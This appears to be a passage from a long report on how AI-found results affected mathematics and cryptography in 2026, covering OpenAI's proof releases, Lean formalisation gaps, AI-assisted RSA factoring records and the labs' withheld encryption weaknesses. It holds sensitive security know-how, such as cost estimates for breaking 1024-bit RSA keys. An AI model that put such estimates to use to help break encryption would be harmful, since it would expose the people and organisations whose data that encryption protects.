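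Withholding the proof while the committee reviews it protects other people from spending months on a flawed argument. But once OpenAI has announced the result, specialists are unlikely to be the first to solve the problem, and they can't build on a method they haven't seen. Some may drop the problem, even though the proof could turn out to be wrong. The committee could reduce the harm by setting a date for its decision or publishing an outline of the argument. OpenAI could also have waited for the committee to finish before announcing the result.

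Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams set a better example on 5 October, the day before the mass release, with *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three of n numbers add to zero, and the all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest route between every two of n points in a network. Computer scientists had assumed that no method could solve 3SUM in substantially fewer than n² steps or APSP in substantially fewer than n³, and had used these assumptions to argue that many other problems are hard too. An internal Anthropic model found a proof that both assumptions are false, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened.

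The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. With a billion numbers, the improvement for 3SUM is a factor of

(10⁹)^(2 − 1.9992) ≈ 1.02,

so even if nothing else changed, the new method would save less than 2 per cent of the steps. The result is important for its ideas and for the arguments that relied on the old assumptions, and two specialists who understand it can explain both. Their paper fits AGMAI's first category, because people take responsibility for the content.

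The arrangement still has drawbacks. Anthropic's model was just as inaccessible to other scientists as OpenAI's, and the two specialists saw a major result before their colleagues did. It would also be hard to repeat on a large scale, because two specialists for each of OpenAI's 372 families would mean 744 people, many of whom would have to put aside their own research. For a few major results a year, though, it is clearly better than a long secret review or a paper that nobody can read.

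### What a computer check leaves open

Lean confirms that a formal statement follows from accepted axioms, but people still have to make sure that the statement means what they intended. A small slip can turn a deep theorem into a trivial one. For example, the fact that there are infinitely many primes can be written as follows:

for every n, there is a number p such that p is prime and p > n.

A careless translation might replace "and" with "if … then":

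for every n, there is a number p such that, if p is prime, then p > n.

The second statement is trivially true because we can always choose p = 4, which isn't prime, so the condition never applies. Lean would accept a proof of it, and anyone who looked only at the green tick would think Lean had checked the theorem about primes. AGMAI therefore wants labs to supply a short, separate file that states what they are trying to prove, so experts can read that instead of the whole proof.

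On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that OpenAI's Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't match the argument in its paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. The problem is still solved, because the Lean proof is enough by itself. But mathematicians can't assume that Lean has checked any given step in the 166-page paper, and the paper's argument could contain a mistake even though the theorem is true. AGMAI had asked labs to link each part of a paper to the matching part of the formal proof, which would reveal this kind of mismatch early.

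A correct proof can also be very hard to learn from. Alpöge's Riemann proof, released only as Lean code, is an extreme case. Jim Portegies, who convened the Leiden working group, told Vels (2026), in *AI in math*, that journal reviewers used to rely on authors to get the details right while they concentrated on whether the work was interesting. Lean can do much of the detailed checking, but reviewers still have to judge whether a result is new and worth reading.

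AI can sometimes help with the explanation as well. Tom Verhoeff, a retired mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, used AI to prove a 1965 conjecture about listing every arrangement of a row of objects by swapping neighbours. His first proof was about 150 pages long, with more than 100,000 lines of Lean. In September he asked Claude Opus 5.5 to start again without using that proof. Within hours the model produced two new ideas, which led to a proof of under 30 pages and about 35,000 lines (Omroep Brabant's *TU/e-wiskundige lost zestig jaar oud probleem op met AI*). Somebody is much more likely to read a proof to the end if it is a fifth as long, though shorter proofs aren't always clearer. OpenAI could have made a similar effort on its most important papers before publishing them.

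### Do solved problems destroy insight or create new questions?

Terence Tao, one of the medallists who signed the September letter, compares AI companies to a guest who dumps raw carcasses on the table and announces that the food problem is solved. He thinks a machine that goes straight to the answer leaves out the lessons, collaborations and new goals that come from working on a problem. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University told AFP that AI had widened the range of things mathematicians can prove but not the range of ideas they can explore (Darik News, *Какво ще правят математиците, ако ИИ сам решава сложни задачи*).

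At a meeting in OpenAI's offices in early August, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told a reporter that high-quality mathematical research might end and human expertise disappear altogether (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He presented this as a worst case, not a forecast.

Others expect the results to give mathematicians more to do. Michael Douglas of Harvard University called the October release the start of a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. For example, computer scientists had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that certain problems can't be solved quickly. OpenAI published a disproof of it on 26 October, so they now have to reconsider how quickly each of those problems could be solved. A solution can end a field devoted to one big question, but it usually adds to a field that offers a way of studying many.

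Both sides could be right at different times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each solved problem leads to two good new questions. The supply of questions for people grows if the next model can solve 9 per cent of them, leaving 1.82, but shrinks if it can solve 60 per cent, leaving 0.8. The threshold is 50 per cent. This calculation leaves out the time people need to understand an answer before they can ask a sensible question about it, so unreadable proofs make the optimistic view less convincing.

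Doctoral students may lose the most. They need open problems that a beginner can solve in a few years. Famous problems are rarely suitable, and the suitable ones are those that a model spending three hours on each question is most likely to solve. Departments could give students credit for simplifying an AI proof or finding the idea behind it, and funding for human understanding could pay for some of that work. But a student who explains an AI's theorem may still find it harder to get a job than one who proved a smaller theorem alone, unless hiring committees change what they reward.

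With little effort, OpenAI could help supervisors by publishing the roughly 3,600 problems that its model apparently failed to solve. Sutherland has already asked for them so that people can judge the model's ability. A supervisor could also use the list to avoid giving a student a problem that an existing model can solve in an afternoon. However, another lab's agents could start working on the same problems the day the list came out.

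## Cryptography: findings withheld for security

Many mathematicians thought OpenAI had released its 722 papers too quickly. In cryptography, by contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed on 5 December 2026 that they had found weaknesses in some of the codes that protect the internet, but said they would not publish their methods. Other organisations have had to change their plans without knowing what the labs found.

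### Why encryption depends on hard problems

When a browser connects to a bank, it has to agree on a secret key with a computer it may never have connected to before, and check that the computer belongs to the bank. *Public-key cryptography* does both. The bank has a public key that anyone may see and a private key that it keeps secret. The two are mathematically linked, but working out the private key from the public one should take an impossibly long time.

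Gongora explains in *Digital security* that several current systems rely on the difficulty of splitting a number into its prime factors. Most people can work out 53 × 61 = 3,233 on paper in a minute, but need longer to find the factors from 3,233 alone. RSA, invented in 1977, uses the same idea with numbers of about 617 digits. The other main system, *elliptic-curve cryptography*, relies on a different problem that is also easy to compute in one direction and hard to reverse.

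Nobody has proved that the mathematical problems encryption relies on are hard. Cryptographers trust them because many capable people have tried to solve them efficiently and failed. If defenders hear that one has become easier to solve, they can move to another system before anybody attacks the old one. But attackers who hear this learn where to look, and have more reason to record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years and an attack becomes practical in ten. An attacker who records the encrypted data today will be able to read it for the last ten of those years, even if the hospital changes systems next month.

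Work to replace RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography was already under way because of quantum computers. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a powerful enough one could break RSA, and elliptic-curve cryptography has the same weakness. Nobody has built such a machine, but in August 2024 NIST published its first three standards for *post-quantum cryptography*, which uses problems that should be hard for quantum computers too.

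### Two factoring records in 16 days

Cryptographers decide how long RSA keys need to be based partly on public attempts to factor a set of challenge numbers. In 2020 a French and American team factored one of 829 bits (250 digits), using the equivalent of 2,700 years on one processor core. Nadia Heninger, a member of the team, said in *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) that regular records were necessary to update advice on key sizes.

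On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu of the software company Cognition raised the factoring record to 862 bits. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that he used a known method and open-source software. Cognition's AI agent, Devin, helped him adapt the code to graphics processors and organise the work. The job took about 4,900 processor-days, worth roughly $414,000, over about two weeks. Scientific American had at first reported that Lu seemed not to have used AI. Anyone could check the result itself by division.

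Steve Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September, with help from Claude and up to 2,048 graphics processors (Freedom Bunker's *Cryptography’s Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team As Anthropic Engineer Sparks Frenzy* (2026)). It is unclear whether he was responding to Lu. By the standard formula for the computation the method needs, the 896-bit number would take about 2.6 times as much as Lu's, or some 12,700 processor-days at Lu's rate. That is about six days on 2,048 processors, so Weis could have started after Lu's announcement, or even after Lu published the technical details on 9 September. But he would also have needed time to prepare the software, and may have begun before he heard of Lu's result.

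The records matter most for old 1024-bit keys. Cryptographers describe a system as having *n* bits of security if breaking it takes about 2ⁿ steps. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, puts an 862-bit RSA key at 74 bits. The usual figures are 80 for a 1024-bit key and 112 for a 2048-bit key, so a 1024-bit key should take

2⁸⁰ ÷ 2⁷⁴ = 64

times as much work as Lu's number. At his prices that is about $26 million, and with 10,000 processors it would take about a month. The estimate is rough, and it ignores both the extra memory that larger numbers need and any further improvement in the software. It fits what Weis concluded, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), which is that many organisations with data centres full of graphics processors can now break 1024-bit keys.

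Cryptographers already recommend keys of at least 2048 bits. On the same figures, a 2048-bit key would take 2³⁸ (about 275 billion) times as much work as Lu's number. Owners of old equipment have more to worry about, especially since a separate academic result lowers the estimate for 1024-bit keys to 2⁶⁵ steps. That result, described in Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, applies only to some uses of RSA and under conditions that are hard to meet.

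### Two sets of findings that Anthropic published

Anthropic had already released other cryptographic findings. In July 2026 it announced in *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* that Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum digital signature method. The attack cut the estimated work of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, or 26 bits, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. They withdrew HAWK from NIST's standards process the day after the announcement because a repaired version would have been too large or slow to compete.

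That is a clear agenda spillover, and it was possible because outsiders could check the finding. Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a complete attack like this one is easy to verify by running the code. A smaller improvement takes more work to verify. Anthropic also reported a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Claude developed it in about a week, but two researchers then spent nearly a month checking it (Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*).

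On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the geometric structures behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The main result is a quantum algorithm that is faster than earlier ones only for keys much larger than anyone uses, and far slower for keys in actual use. Anthropic said the result slightly lowered its long-term confidence in the structured lattices that both standards use, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones (thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*).

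Before publishing, Anthropic showed drafts to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, describes the rumours that followed. Some people believed that a lab had broken 2048-bit RSA, and after Elon Musk said he had heard this, Germany's cybersecurity agency began a review. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI blamed Anthropic and everyone who had kept the secret for causing unnecessary panic. With hindsight, the result could have been published sooner because it threatened nobody, but a few weeks is not long for outside experts to confirm that a result is harmless.

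### What OpenAI and Anthropic withheld

In their joint statement of 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and a software patch can't remove them. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers.

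They had reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to stop the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Restricting the findings is a form of managed access, like Microsoft's handling of its DNA-screening study, but much stricter because even most defenders can't see the details.

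Two days before the statement, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The NSA breaks foreign codes and helps protect American government systems. It wanted any further work to stay with small teams in close contact with the agency, according to Freedom Bunker's *It’s About Keeping It From You* (2026). The *Financial Times* reported that the request followed a discovery other than the lattice result, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that there was a new and valid discovery.

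The companies announced no pause. They defended testing their models for cryptographic ability before release, which the news agency AFP took to mean that the tests were continuing (Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026)). They didn't say whether they had accepted the other part of the reported request, the small teams, which they could have done while continuing to test.

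If the reports are correct, the NSA tried to change two labs' research agendas without a grant, a contract or a published rule. Axios reported that the agency also examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays them, and compared this to a "secret regulatory regime". A company would find it hard to refuse a request from such an agency. Outsiders can't easily measure this influence, since a lab that drops a project for the NSA has no reason to announce it.

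### Whom to tell

A lab with a finding like this can publish it, warn the affected organisations privately and publish after a deadline, share it only with a government, or stop the research. The choice depends on how much each option would speed up defenders and attackers. As an invented example, suppose defenders would normally take 60 months to replace a system but could do it in 12 if they knew about a weakness. Attackers would find a method of attack by themselves in 18 months. A public warning without details would shorten this to 9 months, because attackers would know where to look, and publishing the method would shorten it to 1.

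| What the lab does | Defenders finish (month) | Attackers succeed (month) | Months of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the research, or tells nobody | 60 | 18 | 42 |
| Publishes the method at once | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Gives a public warning without details | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Tells affected organisations, then publishes after 12 months | 12 | 13 | 0 |
| Tells only the government | 12 for the government, 60 for others | 18 | 0 for the government, 42 for others |

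Private notice with a deadline looks like the best option, and it worked for HAWK, which had a handful of designers and no users to protect. It is harder to use for RSA and elliptic curves, which are in browsers, bank cards, phones and power stations worldwide, because a lab can't tell everyone who needs to know and still expect the findings to stay secret for a year. If it tells only some of them, it has to choose who can start preparing first. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said the labs had not shared their findings with it (Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026)).

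Publishing a finding lets everyone check the claim and judge the danger for themselves. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had earlier compared the situation in quantum computing with that of 1939 and 1940, when physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission (Valsorda, 2026). According to the blogger extrasmall0, security experts Aaronson consulted told him to publish anyway, because openness has usually helped defenders more than attackers. That experience comes mostly from software flaws, which a company can often fix within weeks. Replacing the mathematics behind a cryptographic system takes years, and some devices will never get an update.

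A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove that they have a method without revealing how it works. Google has used one for a result on quantum attacks, according to extrasmall0. OpenAI and Anthropic could do the same, or let independent cryptographers see the findings in confidence. Either step would make the warning easier to trust, but a convincing proof would also encourage attackers.

Sharing a finding with a government gets it quickly to people who can protect military and intelligence systems, but the agency that receives it might also want to exploit the weakness. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had pushed a flawed random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, into a NIST standard. NIST withdrew its recommendation in 2014. In 2015, the House of Representatives voted 383 to 43 to stop NIST from using its funds to consult the NSA about altering standards, but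 the measure never became law. Its sponsor, Thomas Massie, now expects AI to find other hidden weaknesses. There is no evidence that the December advice is a similar attempt to weaken encryption, and independent cryptographers also recommend moving to post-quantum systems, so organisations don't have to rely on the NSA's advice alone.

The case for a pause is that spies could steal any new finding. Intelligence officials reportedly fear that China could take the labs' work and use it. A pause would also give defenders time to catch up. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

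In the example, Goldwasser expects attackers to succeed in about 18 months whatever American labs do. If attackers needed 70 months, silence would leave nobody exposed, because defenders would finish their normal replacement first. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that other groups could too, and that she is right about a long pause. A short delay before starting new attacks is easier to justify, provided the labs keep working on replacements.

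### Who changed their plans

On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography at once, citing discoveries that AI companies had disclosed. It asked the operators to list the cryptography they depend on, require post-quantum protection in new purchases and plan to replace hardware they can't update (MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*).

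| Organisation | Change announced |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Move their own systems by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now |
| Google | From 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate issuers' keys that use the elliptic curve P-256 |
| Mozilla | Firefox will prefer another curve, P-384, where post-quantum key exchange isn't available |
| NIST | Will publish a faster timetable for retiring older systems, but has given no dates |

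A website's *certificate*, digitally signed by an issuer, shows that the site is genuine. Anyone who worked out the issuer's private key could impersonate any site. Infobae reports that 27.5 per cent of the 629 million certificates issued in November came from issuers that use P-256 keys. After the deadline, Chrome users who visit an affected site will see a full-page warning (Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*).

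Google and Mozilla are both using stopgaps. P-384 is also an elliptic curve, and Google's own certificate business has switched its default to RSA. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said AI companies had briefed him, and he advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. If he is right, these changes may help only briefly. But Google has few better choices, because Chrome won't support post-quantum certificates until early 2027. Mozilla has gone further with key exchange, and post-quantum methods already protect 52 per cent of the secure connections that Firefox starts (HeadTopics' *GoogleとMozilla、楕円曲線暗号P-256の使用終了と量子耐性暗号へ移行*).

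Some of the urgency had other causes. Earlier in 2026 Google had called for cryptography to be ready for quantum computers by 2029 (Semafor's *Cryptography must prepare for quantum computing, Google warns*), and an executive order had moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030 (The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*). The decisions on P-256 are better evidence of the labs' influence, because they came within two days of the NSA's notice and concern a specific older system. Britain still asks large organisations to plan by 2028 and finish by 2035 (Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*), although the head of its cyber centre has urged those with sensitive data to go faster.

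Some cryptocurrency developers moved people or money to security before the labs had confirmed anything, largely because of earlier AI results and rumours. In November the Ethereum Foundation doubled its protocol security team and called AI a more urgent risk than quantum computing (The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026)). Another Ethereum group, Ethlabs, withdrew a proposal to make the network faster so that it could spend the effort on security.

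Twenty-one academic cryptographers also formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group in late November to advise on disclosing and planning for a break in encryption. The group didn't explain on its website how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority (Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026)). It reviewed Anthropic's lattice papers and recommended *hybrid* systems, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break them all. It also asked NIST to standardise a wider range of designs, even if some are less efficient.

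Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan, a member of the group, wants labs to give academics their strongest models and enough computing power to test them. He also wants labs to report the attacks that failed. A cryptographer choosing between two systems would learn a lot from a report that a model had spent a month attacking each and broken only one. It is too early to tell whether academics will change what they study, since a new research project can take months to start and years to publish.

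### What a warning tells rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic gave no technical details, but outsiders began narrowing down the possibilities within hours of the NSA's notice. The investor Nic Carter suggested that a lab had found a faster way to attack RSA or elliptic curves on ordinary computers, or that the NSA was worried about the lattice result (The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026)). Three days later, the labs ruled out any link to the lattice papers. Several cryptographers pointed to the elliptic curve P-256 because the NSA had dropped it from its recommendations in 2015 (CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*). Google and Mozilla then moved away from P-256, although Mozilla said it had no inside information.

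None of this proves that P-256 is weak. Google may have been acting out of caution, and the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi saw no sign that the browser makers thought a practical break existed. But a rival lab can start its agents on the most likely candidates the same day, without waiting for proof, much as OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes problem because of a rumour. This warning is more reliable than that rumour was, because two competing companies and a British official have confirmed that there is something to find.

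Defenders can't avoid giving some of these clues. A browser maker has to name the system it is dropping so that websites know what to replace, and anyone can read that notice. Even small disclosures can reveal more than intended. Before Anthropic published its lattice papers, Kobeissi posted a digital fingerprint of the main paper's title to prove later that he had seen it. Anyone can test a guess against such a fingerprint, although nobody can work backwards from it to the title. Less than an hour later, somebody posted the exact title, apparently with help from Google's Gemini (Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026)).

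Nobody has said publicly that the warning changed their research on breaking codes. A company that found the same weakness would have the same reasons as OpenAI and Anthropic to keep the details secret, and a foreign intelligence agency would probably not announce that it had found anything.
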